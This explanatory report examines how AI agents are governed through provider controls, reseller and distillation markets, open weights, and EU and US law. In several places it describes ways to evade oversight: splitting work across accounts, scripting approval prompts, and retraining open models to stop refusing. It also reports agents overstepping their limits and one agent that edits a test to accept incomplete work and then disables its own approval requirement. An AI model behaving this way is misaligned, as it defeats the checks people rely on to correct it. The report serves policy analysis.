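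On 7 October Anthropic added monthly API credits to its Max and Team plans. The credits are worth $100 or $200 on the individual plans, and customers can spend them in any scaffold. Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) says that the Agent SDK and `claude -p` still count towards ordinary plan limits when a subscriber signs in with their plan. Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* still bars other developers from offering a Claude login in their own applications or sending users' requests through subscription credentials, but they may host an unmodified copy of Claude Code that each user signs in to.

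OpenAI did the opposite. It worked with OpenCode's developers in January, and in May Zed (2026) announced that customers could use their ChatGPT subscriptions in its editor's built-in agent. OpenClaw also tells its users to sign in with a ChatGPT account. OpenAI gained customers from Anthropic's restrictions, so its policy may not last if agents become as expensive for it to serve as they are for Anthropic.

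The dispute shows that a provider can influence which scaffold its customers use and how much they pay, but Anthropic never tried to abolish scaffolds, so the dispute isn't evidence that a provider could. Even Anthropic's narrower restrictions were hard to enforce, since a subscriber could have one program operate another. Customers could also move work to another company's model. The OpenClaw user at Forrester switched the assistant to Kimi 2.5 for about a twentieth of the cost and kept the Claude subscription for serious programming.

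### Rate and spending limits

A rate limit caps the number of requests or tokens an account can use in a given time. It slows an agent down even if the provider doesn't know what the agent is for. An agent that sends three requests a second would run 30 times more slowly under a limit of one every ten seconds. During an attack, the delay could give the victim's security staff time to notice.

But one request every ten seconds is 8,640 a day, far more than an agent needs to book a trip to Lisbon. A limit low enough to prevent such a short task would make the model useless for many ordinary products. The furniture shop's chatbot might answer hundreds of customers in one evening through one account. Providers therefore commonly give larger limits to customers with a record of payment, and an attacker who steals an established customer's key gets the larger limit too.

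Someone can also get around a limit by dividing the work among several accounts. In the example above, thirty accounts would restore the original speed. Identity checks make this harder, and Anthropic has begun to tie its usage limits to them. In October it removed the five-hour limit from its $200 plan, now called Ultra, but only for verified accounts. Infobae's *Anthropic cambia el nombre de sus planes Claude Max 5x y 20x* (2026) reported that newer accounts keep the limit until they complete verification, a requirement Anthropic said was meant to prevent fraud and abuse. The weekly limits still apply to everyone.

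Spending limits work best against accidents. Under Anthropic's *Monthly API credits for Max and Team plans*, requests stop when the credit runs out unless the customer has bought more or set up automatic payments. In April, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. A round that used 20,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, without caching, would cost 6.75 cents. At that rate, a $100 credit would pay for about 1,480 rounds, or nearly 30 tasks of 50 rounds each.

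This protects a beginner whose agent gets stuck in a loop overnight, but it would do little to stop the 2025 extortionist, whose ransom demands were far larger.

### Withheld tool calls and human confirmation

A provider could offer formal tool calls only to customers it trusts. Other customers could still imitate tool calls in plain text, as AutoGPT did. Their agents might then be harder to monitor, because software can inspect a formal list of tools more easily than commands scattered through a long prompt.

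Requiring a person to approve each important action has a similar weakness. A provider's own scaffold can pause before deleting a file and wait for the user to press a button, although Claude Code and Codex let users switch off such checks. When the scaffold belongs to a customer, the approval reaches the provider as text, which a program can write as easily as a person can.

The provider could instead contact the account holder directly, for example by sending a message to their phone after every 20 requests and refusing further requests until they respond. An agent that sends 3,000 requests a day would then need 150 approvals. Many people would probably start approving requests without reading the messages, and a fraudster could write a program to answer them. The provider would also have to explain each decision to the account holder using only what the scaffold had sent.

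Requiring a person to confirm an agent's actions is more useful against overreach by the agent than against deliberate misuse by its user. Confirmation might have saved Summer Yue's email, but it would not have stopped the 2025 espionage campaign, because the operators were already approving the important steps.

### Classifiers

A provider can also run a classifier that estimates whether each request or answer breaks its rules. The classifier can act within seconds, before the customer receives the answer, so it works well for requests that are dangerous by themselves, such as a request for instructions for making a weapon. It works less well on the fraudulent bookkeeping scaffold, whose individual requests look normal. Giving the classifier more of the conversation helps, but the scaffold controls how much of the conversation each request includes.

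Agents also produce more false alarms because they make more requests. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one harmless request in 10,000, independently of the others. A person who sends 50 requests a day has a 0.5 per cent chance of a false alarm that day, while an agent that sends 3,000 has a 26 per cent chance. A provider that closed accounts after a single alarm would soon lose many of its honest customers who use agents. If it waited for several alarms, a careful attacker could do more before losing access.

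### Reviewing whole accounts

Weak signs can be stronger evidence when combined. A request to test a company's login page is ordinary security work. It looks more suspicious if the same account has claimed to work for three security firms, pays with a card that a banned account used, and is testing 30 companies at once. Anthropic detected the espionage campaign through a similar pattern.

Even an accurate automatic check produces mostly false alarms when abuse is rare. Suppose 100 of a provider's 1,000,000 accounts belong to abusers, and the check flags 95 per cent of those accounts and 1 per cent of the honest ones. It then flags 95 abusive accounts and 9,999 honest ones, so fewer than one in 100 flagged accounts belong to abusers.

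The provider could pass the flagged accounts to a second check and then a third. The next table shows the results if each check is as accurate as the first and makes its errors independently.

| | Abusers still flagged | Honest accounts still flagged | Abusers among flagged accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Second check | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Third check | 86 | 1 | 99% |

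Each check also misses a few abusers, so by the end 14 of the original 100 have escaped. This may be acceptable if the alternative is banning thousands of honest customers.

The assumption that the two checks err independently is strong, because many of the honest accounts flagged by the first might belong to real security testers, whose requests look like an attacker's however often someone reads them. If the second check wrongly flagged half of these honest accounts, about 5,000 would remain, and fewer than 2 per cent of the accounts still flagged would belong to abusers. New evidence, such as payment records, a complaint from a victim, or a letter showing that the target agreed to the test, would therefore add more than a second reading of the same transcripts.

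Human reviewers can look for such evidence, but at half an hour per account, checking 10,094 accounts would take about 5,000 hours, or nearly three people's work for a year. If a good second check first narrowed these to 190 accounts, reviewing them would take 95 hours.

The provider can also start with a smaller group where abuse is more common. If 50 of the 100 abusers were among 10,000 accounts doing security work, the original check would flag about 48 abusers and 100 honest customers in that group. Nearly one in three flagged accounts would belong to an abuser, but the check would miss the 50 abusers outside the group.

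How certain a provider needs to be also depends on how it plans to respond. It could slow a flagged account or ask for identification on fairly weak evidence, but close the account only after a person has reviewed it. In January, Anthropic's filters banned paying subscribers without this review, even though they had only used a scaffold that wasn't allowed.

### When the provider keeps no records

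A provider can look for patterns over weeks only if it keeps records, and some customers don't want it to keep any. A law firm may be unwilling to send a client's documents to a company that stores them. Under an arrangement called zero data retention, the provider generally agrees not to store requests and answers after returning the answer. Under Anthropic's terms, zero data retention isn't available to every organisation, and it is one of two arrangements under which the company's healthcare privacy agreement can cover Claude Code.

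If the provider deletes the text of requests, a classifier can still check each one as it arrives, but nobody can later read a month of an account's work or search old requests for a newly discovered method of attack. Without stored transcripts, Anthropic might never have found Claude's January 2026 break-in.

If its agreement allows, a provider can delete the text but keep information such as the number of requests, their timing and the classifier's scores. This might have revealed the unusual pace of the espionage campaign. It would be much less useful for detecting the bookkeeping fraud, where the pace is normal and a reviewer would need to read the emails. Providers can also refuse zero retention for their riskiest services, as Anthropic generally does in its cybersecurity programme. However, this gives an honest penetration tester less privacy than a hospital, and it doesn't affect a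 fraudster who needs only the ordinary model.

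## Access beyond the provider's control

A provider can review, slow or close an account, but a banned customer keeps the scaffold and needs only another model. The customer can sign up with a competitor, buy access from an unofficial reseller, use a stolen key or download an open-weight model. A company with enough money can also collect a model's answers and train its own model on them.

### Moving to another provider

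Changing providers can take a few minutes, because many companies accept requests in OpenAI's API format. The user enters a new address, key and model name in the scaffold's settings, and the goal, memory and tools stay the same. Routing services make this easier by offering many companies' models through one account. *KeyPooling* (2026) cites an estimate that one of them, OpenRouter, handled about 2 per cent of all language-model tokens in May 2026. Most of its customers probably want lower prices or more choice, so the estimate is weak evidence of how many people switch to escape a ban.

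Switching providers can make an agent worse, since scaffold instructions written for one model may work poorly with another. The new provider also has its own rules, but someone with a harmful purpose needs only one provider to approve an account. If five providers each independently turned away 90 per cent of malicious applicants, 41 per cent of those who applied to all five would still get at least one account.

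Some operators use several providers at once. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a China-based studio whose dating apps showed users about three characters played by Claude for every real person. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these characters talked to at least 25,000 people. The studio paid the real people, and another company's model suggested their replies. A third model made pictures. Each provider saw only part of the fraud. Anthropic banned the accounts and told the other companies what it knew, which is the most a provider can do about work sent to another company's model.

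### Resold and stolen access

An unofficial reseller sends a customer's request to the provider through an account the reseller controls, then passes back the answer. The provider sees only the reseller's account. The customer usually pays less, avoids the provider's identity checks, and can use models in countries where the provider doesn't sell them.

Many of these customers are not criminals. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched the code published with research papers and found 17 such services used in 187 papers. Most of those papers' authors worked in places such as China, where the leading American companies restrict access. The operators of 15 services did not disclose a verifiable identity, and four services had closed by the time the team finished writing.

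Resellers can charge so little because they often don't pay the full price themselves. A service called Poison Claude charged 5 to 15 per cent of Anthropic's prices by pooling accounts that came with free credits, according to The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026). A configuration error revealed that the service had 881 users, and its operator could read everything they sent.

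Other resellers use stolen keys. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reported that a service called Jet Night offered unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month. Google's researchers believe it could make a profit at that price only with stolen keys. One of its suppliers made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours with keys stolen from one organisation, which was billed nearly $1 million. At that pace, a spending limit of $5,000 a day would have stopped the calls in about two and a half minutes.

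Some scaffolds are now designed to run on stolen API keys. According to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026), a seller on a criminal forum offers an agent that looks for weaknesses in a list of targets. The buyer supplies the stolen keys and sets a maximum budget. The seller claims 1,072 findings on 199 machines, but nobody has verified this claim.

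Customers of resellers may not get the model they paid for. Zhang and colleagues checked whether 24 models offered by three of the services were what the sellers claimed, and 11 failed. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84 per cent through the official API and about 37 per cent through the resellers. The number of people buying resold access therefore overstates how many reach the strongest models.

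Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. They compared the resellers' answers to factual questions with answers from the official APIs, and found differences at seven of the ten cheap resellers and two of the ten that charged the official price or more. With so few services, the gap between the two groups could be due to chance. Five resellers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens per request than the official API did for the same text, and at least one charged for the extra tokens. A user whose agent made 50 calls could be charged for as many as 3 million tokens that the scaffold never sent.

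Four resellers also returned tool calls when the request disallowed them. Wu and colleagues did not run these calls, and they found no malicious additions in 3,332 responses to ordinary programming requests. But a reseller can read and change everything that passes through it, so a scaffold that runs whatever it receives lets the reseller act on the customer's computer.

A provider can disrupt access by closing a reseller's account or revoking a stolen key. Jet Night has announced several outages, probably because victims found the thefts and cancelled their keys. But it is hard to find the right accounts and keep the reseller out. In one case, Anthropic found that a single account served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. Reviewing the account as a whole would mix one customer's suspicious requests with everyone else's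 harmless ones. In another case, criminals used a stolen key for about three weeks, partly to attack other organisations. The key's owner may notice the bill before the provider detects a problem with the requests.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A competitor can do it too, by sending many prompts through an API and training a model on the answers. The result is a separate model, which the original provider can't monitor or switch off.

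Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That September, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a much larger campaign and said it had stopped campaigns by seven Chinese labs since the February announcement.

| Company | Announced | Exchanges with Claude |
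|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Alibaba | September 2026 | Over 151 million, from May to July |

The campaigns concentrated on the abilities an agent needs most, such as tool use, programming and long tasks. Individual prompts often looked ordinary. Anthropic's example was a request to act as an expert data analyst, which became suspicious only when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, an average of fewer than 860 per account. That volume is unremarkable for a programmer using a coding agent.

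Resellers supplied much of the access. One network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with other customers' requests. Some resellers also saved their customers' conversations and sold them as training data. When Anthropic banned one of Alibaba's groups of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group.

#### How strong the evidence is

Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and it used the February campaigns to argue for restrictions on chip exports. It has not published the records behind its figures. It says it identified the companies from internet addresses and other technical details. In Moonshot's case, it says these details matched the public profiles of senior staff.

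Others have made similar accusations. OpenAI told a US congressional committee in February that DeepSeek had distilled its models, as Liu (2026) reported in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*. Throughout 2025, Google blocked attempts to extract its models, but it attributed them to companies and researchers around the world, according to ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks*. In September, three US agencies issued a joint warning naming six Chinese companies, including all four in the table. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reported the agencies' claim that the companies had extracted billions of tokens since 2024.

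DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly when TechInformed reported on the February accusations. China's Ministry of Commerce called the September warning groundless. A ministry spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). That description of the technique is accurate, but it doesn't address the fake accounts.

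It is harder to tell how much the distilled answers helped. The US agencies wrote that distillation campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, CyberScoop reported. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that several researchers objected when American officials said the same of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July. The researchers said there was no evidence for the claim and pointed to the model's technical innovations. Counting exchanges doesn't show what a model would have been like without them.

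#### What a provider can do about it

Anthropic looks for coordinated accounts, shares information with other companies, and has tightened checks on the educational, research and start-up programmes that fraudsters used most. It also tries to keep Claude's full reasoning out of its answers, because that reasoning is especially useful for training. One lab tried more than 12,000 requests to get around this, and a few worked.

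Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser, argued in April that the abilities of distilled models might not last as companies got better at detecting distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). But detection would have to be very thorough. If Anthropic had blocked nine tenths of Alibaba's exchanges, about 15 million would still have got through, nearly as many as in the three February campaigns combined. Anthropic's research found that even fewer exchanges can considerably improve a model.

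Limiting who can use a model seems to work better. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it had offered only to selected customers. A provider that limits access this way gives up most of its potential customers, so the approach suits only a few models.

### Open weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't take them back, because each downloaded copy works without any connection to the developer. If someone discovers a dangerous ability after release, the developer can remove the file from its website, but other people can keep sharing their copies.

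Users can also change the model, for example by training it further to stop refusing requests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, says such changes are often easy to make. Safeguards hardly hindered AISI's tests of open models' hacking skills. According to the security company Bitsight, members of criminal forums increasingly discuss open-weight models, and some rank the models by how readily they comply.

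The largest open models need expensive servers. Users who can't afford them can pay a hosting company, which can check requests and ban customers much as OpenAI does. Someone who wants to avoid such checks can rent a server and install the model there, or choose a smaller model. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from the research group Epoch AI, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for a home computer match the best available models within a year.

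#### Licences

Developers usually attach a licence to the weights, and some licences forbid harmful uses, but a licence doesn't stop the model from running. To enforce it, the developer has to discover the violation, identify the user and win a case in a court with power over that person. The law is also unsettled on whether copyright protects weights, since an automatic process sets the numbers. A developer might have to rely on contract law instead, which is difficult if the user got the file from someone else and never agreed to any terms.

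Licences can still influence established companies, which have assets to lose and lawyers who read the terms, but are unlikely to deter an extortionist who is already committing more serious crimes.

#### Making safeguards harder to remove

Researchers have tried to build open models whose safeguards survive further training. In 2024 Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues trained a model to resist simulated attempts to remove its safeguards. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues soon showed that small changes to such attacks could defeat this defence.

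Another approach is to leave dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological threats before training several fairly small models. The models stayed weak in this area even after further training on 300 million tokens of such text, and their other abilities did not noticeably suffer. But they could still use the missing information if it was in the prompt, and a scaffold with a search tool can put it there.

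The method is also hard to apply to agents in general. A developer may be able to leave out texts about viruses, but a scaffold needs the same abilities that make a model useful, such as planning, programming and following instructions. AISI concluded that no current approach guarantees safety, although combining several could reduce the risk.

#### The case for releasing weights

A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patients' records to anyone. This avoids the conflict between privacy and monitoring that arises when a provider keeps records. A business can adapt the model to its work and rely on it not to change or disappear, whereas OpenAI's customers lost GPT-4 when the company retired it. Researchers can examine the weights directly, which some of AISI's safety research depends on.

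Open models also give customers an alternative when a provider raises its prices. In AISI's tests, on tasks that both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and the open model GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5.

Defenders use open models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, replied that attackers adapt faster, since a ransomware gang, unlike a hospital, can change its methods in a week.

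Whether the benefits of open release justify the risks depends on the model. The benefits are large for ordinary office work, where an agent's mistakes and misuse do limited damage. The risk is harder to justify when a model can break into networks by itself, because its release cannot be undone.

### How far open models trail

Researchers measure the lag between open and closed models by taking the best open model, finding the closed model that performed about as well when it came out, and counting the time between their releases. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, on 70 short hacking tasks, a lag of four months. On longer simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. In 2025, AISI had mostly measured lags of 6 to 10 months.

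Epoch AI's latest estimates put the lag at 6 to 7 months for hacking skills (October 2026) and four months for AI abilities overall (May 2026). The overall estimate was about three months in October 2025. There is no clear trend, since the lag apparently shrank in AISI's tests and grew in Epoch AI's overall estimates.

The measured lag of open models also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones. This is probably because developers can train for questions they have seen, so public tests may make open models look better than they are.

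A few months is a large difference at the current pace. If open models follow the same path as closed models, six months behind, METR's doubling time of 3.6 months implies that the best closed models can handle tasks about three times as long as the best open ones can.

One of AISI's simulated attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, reported that Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts, while the best public closed models did so in six or seven. An attacker could try again, and if each attempt had an independent one in ten chance of success, ten attempts would give a 65 per cent chance of at least one success. On a real network, though, each failure might alert defenders, which the simulation did not include.

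### What the delay is worth

If these estimates hold, keeping a capability behind an API delays its spread by several months to a year but doesn't prevent it. Anthropic expected the same when it restricted Mythos Preview in April. AISI cautioned that its results don't show whether open models will match Mythos Preview's jump in hacking ability as quickly.

The benefit of the delay depends on how defenders use it. Suppose a closed model can find a certain kind of flaw, and an open model can do the same six months later. A bank that fixes all such flaws in four months is ready two months before the open model arrives. A hospital that needs 18 months is exposed to the open model for a year. Had the first model been open, the bank would have been exposed for four months and the hospital for 18, so the delay removes all of the bank's exposure but only a third of the hospital's.

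Defenders also have to deliver security fixes sooner after writing them. Epoch AI reported in October that the open model GLM-5.3 had turned fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of about $1,000 per release. The fixes were public, so the model only had to identify the flaws they corrected. Faster delivery would have helped here, but keeping stronger models behind an API would not have.

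Other harms involve no flaw to fix. A fraudster who uses an agent to email a company's customers relies on the customers' trust, and a six-month delay leaves little time to change how people check payment requests. A bank could use the delay to start confirming new account details by phone, but if it doesn't, the delay only postpones the fraud.

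## Rules for those who build agents and for the services agents use

Someone who runs an agent on an open model avoids every control at the API but is still subject to the law. The agent also still has to use other people's websites, banks and mail servers. Legislators and the operators of those services can therefore limit agents that no model provider can see.

### Who answers for a mistake

Suppose a freelance bookkeeper in Dublin asks an agent to cancel a duplicate reservation in her account on a booking website. She runs a free scaffold on her own computer and pays for a model through an API. Her browser also stores the password for a client's account, which belongs to a guesthouse. The agent signs in to the guesthouse's account by mistake and cancels all 40 of its August reservations, at a cost of €9,000.

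The bookkeeper is the easiest person to hold responsible. She chose to run the agent, gave it a browser containing a client's password, and has a contract with the guesthouse. She would probably have to pay even though she never asked for these cancellations. A 2025 California law, AB 316, prevents people who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The guesthouse would still have to prove its case.

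The scaffold's author could have prevented the mistake by making the agent ask before it signed in anywhere. The author may have disclaimed all liability, as AutoGPT's creator did, but a disclaimer binds at most the people who accepted it, and the guesthouse never did. To hold the author liable, the guesthouse would still have to show that a volunteer programmer owed a duty to strangers, which is far from settled. A new EU directive on defective products, which covers software that comes onto the market after 9 December 2026, would not help the guesthouse. It exempts free software published outside a business, and it compensates people for lost data only if they did not use the data for work.

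The model's provider could see that the agent was cancelling reservations, but probably not that they belonged to someone else. The booking website could see the problem most clearly, because it received 40 cancellations within a minute from an account that normally makes one or two a week. It could have asked the guesthouse to confirm the cancellations or kept them reversible for an hour.

The law firm Steptoe warned in *AI Agents* that it may be difficult to divide responsibility among so many parties. Evidence is part of the problem. Gertler and colleagues pointed out that AI laws in the EU, Colorado and South Korea require some documentation, but none prescribes a common record of the scaffold in which a model ran. They also cited preliminary experiments by OpenAI in which replacing its research setup with the scaffold and instructions from its products could cut its models' measured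 tendency to break into systems outside a test's limits more than 100-fold. That figure comes from one evaluation, but it suggests that a court would need to know the scaffold and instructions as well as the model.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for AI models and AI systems. A model becomes part of a system when someone adds components such as a user interface. The Act has no category for agents, but the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and counts as an AI system, so both sets of rules can apply. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that the model's provider and the agent's provider may be different companies with different obligations.

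In the Dublin case, the company that trained the model has the duties of a model provider. The scaffold's author may be the provider of the system, and the bookkeeper is its deployer because she uses it for work. Neither would have many duties, because the heaviest ones apply to listed high-risk uses such as hiring, and cancelling reservations is not listed. *Agentic AI* (Warthon, 2026) contrasts an agent that ranks job candidates, which is a listed use, with one that reads its owner's calendar and reminds them about bills, which is outside the Act's scope. The high-risk rules take effect on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

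The Act already prohibits certain forms of harmful manipulation, and since 2 August 2026 interactive systems have had to tell people that they are dealing with AI. The Commission's guidelines include agents among these systems, according to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update*. Because the duty is to inform people, it does not require an agent to identify itself to a website's servers.

#### Autonomy, tools and systemic risk

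Providers of the most powerful models have additional duties if a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this when training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, but the Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, including its autonomy and access to tools. A company that trains a model for long autonomous work could therefore have duties that it would not have for a chat model of the same size.

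An outsider can add tools after this assessment. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which providers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the Act, partly addresses this. Its safety chapter covers only providers of models with systemic risk, not AI systems, but under it, those providers should also consider the software into which others may foreseeably integrate the model.

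The Code is more specific about testing. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must use at least state-of-the-art methods for bringing out a model's abilities. These methods must match both the model's expected use and the abilities of people who might misuse it. Examples include scaffolding, tools and further training. A signatory that expected customers to build agents but tested the model only with bare prompts would not meet this requirement. The requirement still can't cover scaffolds that customers write later.

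The Code is weaker on harm that arises between agents. Gardhouse and Oueslati objected in *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents* that the Code acknowledges risks from interactions in which no single output is harmful, but gives providers no guidance on reducing them. The same gap would apply to an attack split into tasks that each look harmless.

#### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it and require corrective measures. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains.

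The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* assigns enforcement of the rules on transparency and prohibited practices to the Commission's AI Office when the same company provides both the system and its underlying model. National authorities supervise most other systems. The AI Office would therefore supervise Claude Code, while national authorities would normally supervise OpenClaw, which works with many companies' models. OpenClaw is also exempt from much of the AI Act because it is free open-source software.

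A speaker from The Future Society, a nonprofit, argued in *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act* that model providers bear particular responsibility because they have the most expertise and resources. This is persuasive for dangers that come from the model, but less so for the Dublin case, where the simplest precaution was to keep a client's password away from the agent.

### The United States

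The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act, but several states have passed their own laws. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. They must report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and the largest must also publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. These risks include a model carrying out a cyberattack, theft or extortion without meaningful human oversight, but only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. New York passed a similar law in December 2025 that requires reports within 72 hours. Neither law is aimed at people who write scaffolds, and the guesthouse's €9,000 is far below California's damage threshold.

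Federal proposals for customer verification have focused on computing power. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report some large training runs. It concerned rented computers on which customers can install their own software, so the proposal would probably not have covered a company that only sells answers from a model. A rule in effect since 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month. The rule can restrict who trains or runs large models, but it does not distinguish agents from other uses.

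Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a much broader prohibition in September 2026, which has not become law. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set rules.

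*Reason* magazine reported in November that the bill would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits. The sponsors' summary mentions the dangerous capabilities of subverting shutdown commands and conducting unauthorised cyberattacks, but does not name autonomy as a precursor trait. An agent that books trips would have neither capability, however long it ran unsupervised. But the first definition includes systems that someone could "easily" modify to reach human-level abilities, and adding a scaffold is an easy modification. A model could therefore fall under the ban because of what it can do in a loop, even if its developer sold it only as a chatbot.

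### Official restrictions on OpenClaw

Some governments have restricted a particular scaffold rather than a model. China's industry ministry warned in February 2026 that badly configured copies of OpenClaw could expose users to cyberattacks and data leaks. In March, Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities had warned government agencies and state-owned companies, including large banks, against installing OpenClaw on office computers.

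These measures resemble an employer's rules for its staff more than a ban on the software. An agency can inspect its own computers and discipline an employee who ignores the warning, but it has no comparable control over people who run OpenClaw at home. Reid and colleagues made the general point that an organisation can change or stop any agent in a system if it governs all of them, but once its agents deal with strangers' agents on the open internet, many of the useful controls depend on public infrastructure and collective action.

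### Limits on what an agent can do

Gertler and colleagues distinguished two ways to restrict an agent on the user's side. A sandbox sets technical boundaries, such as which files and websites the agent's programs can reach. A permission model determines which actions inside those boundaries the agent may take without asking. In their example, a research agent can search and read freely but needs approval to sign in, upload a file or submit a form.

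An agent may need both a sandbox and an approval rule. Either a sandbox without access to saved passwords or a rule requiring approval before signing in would have protected the guesthouse. But a sandbox alone would not have stopped the agent from cancelling the wrong reservation in the bookkeeper's own account, because the agent needed access to that account. If a program has already escaped its boundary, an approval rule alone is little use.

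An instruction in the prompt is not a permission rule, because the model may ignore it or the scaffold may drop it, as happened with Summer Yue's inbox. The agent must also not be able to change its own permissions. Gertler and colleagues described an agent that edits a test to accept incomplete work, then gives a new tool write access, then turns off the approval requirement for that tool. A reviewer who saw only one of these changes might consider it minor.

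Services can set limits too. The booking website could issue agents a separate credential that works for only one account, expires after a day and allows one cancellation. An agent could still cancel the wrong reservation, but it could not cancel all of the guesthouse's reservations.

#### Confirming payments

Banks are especially well placed to require confirmation. EU rules generally require two forms of identification for online payments, such as a password and a registered phone, and tie the approval to a particular amount and recipient. If an agent tries to buy a €412 ticket to Lisbon, the bank can show the amount and the airline's name on the traveller's phone. Unlike an API provider's confirmation request, that message does not depend on what the scaffold reports, so the scaffold can't understate the amount.

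The bank can't tell whether the ticket is for the right day. Some payments, including many small ones, are also exempt from the check, so an agent could waste money in small amounts. A prepaid card with €600 on it would limit that loss without requiring the traveller to approve anything.

#### Agent identifiers

The identifier that Shavit and colleagues propose, which links an agent to a responsible person, needs protection against forgery. One method in development, Web Bot Auth, uses digital signatures. The company that operates an agent publishes a public key and signs each request with the matching private key. A website can then check that the request came from that company's software and block one misbehaving agent without blocking all the others.

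The signature does not show what the agent is trying to do. It also does not identify the agents that matter most, because a fraudster has no reason to sign anything and can make the agent behave like an ordinary browser. Websites could refuse all unsigned automation, but they would have to recognise it first. Even honest companies have little reason to identify their agents if websites then turn them away.

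### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, an AI search company, has tested how far the law supports a website that refuses agents. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can sign in to a user's Amazon account, compare products and place orders. Amazon sued in November 2025, complaining that the assistant did not identify itself and that Perplexity had ignored requests to stop. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to block agents because they "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising, as The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* reported.

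The main legal question was whose permission an agent needs to use a website. In 2016 the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled against Power Ventures, a company that used Facebook members' accounts with their consent. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that Facebook could still revoke the company's access, and that continuing after a formal demand to stop violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Judge Maxine Chesney took a similar view of Perplexity on 9 March 2026. She found that it probably had the users' permission but not Amazon's, and barred its assistant from Amazon's site while the case continued.

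The Ninth Circuit lifted the ban on 4 August after examining how the assistant works. The browser takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers return instructions for the next step. The user's computer then communicates with Amazon. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court therefore regarded the user as the one who accessed Amazon, with the assistant's help. Facebook's case was different because Power Ventures' own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook.

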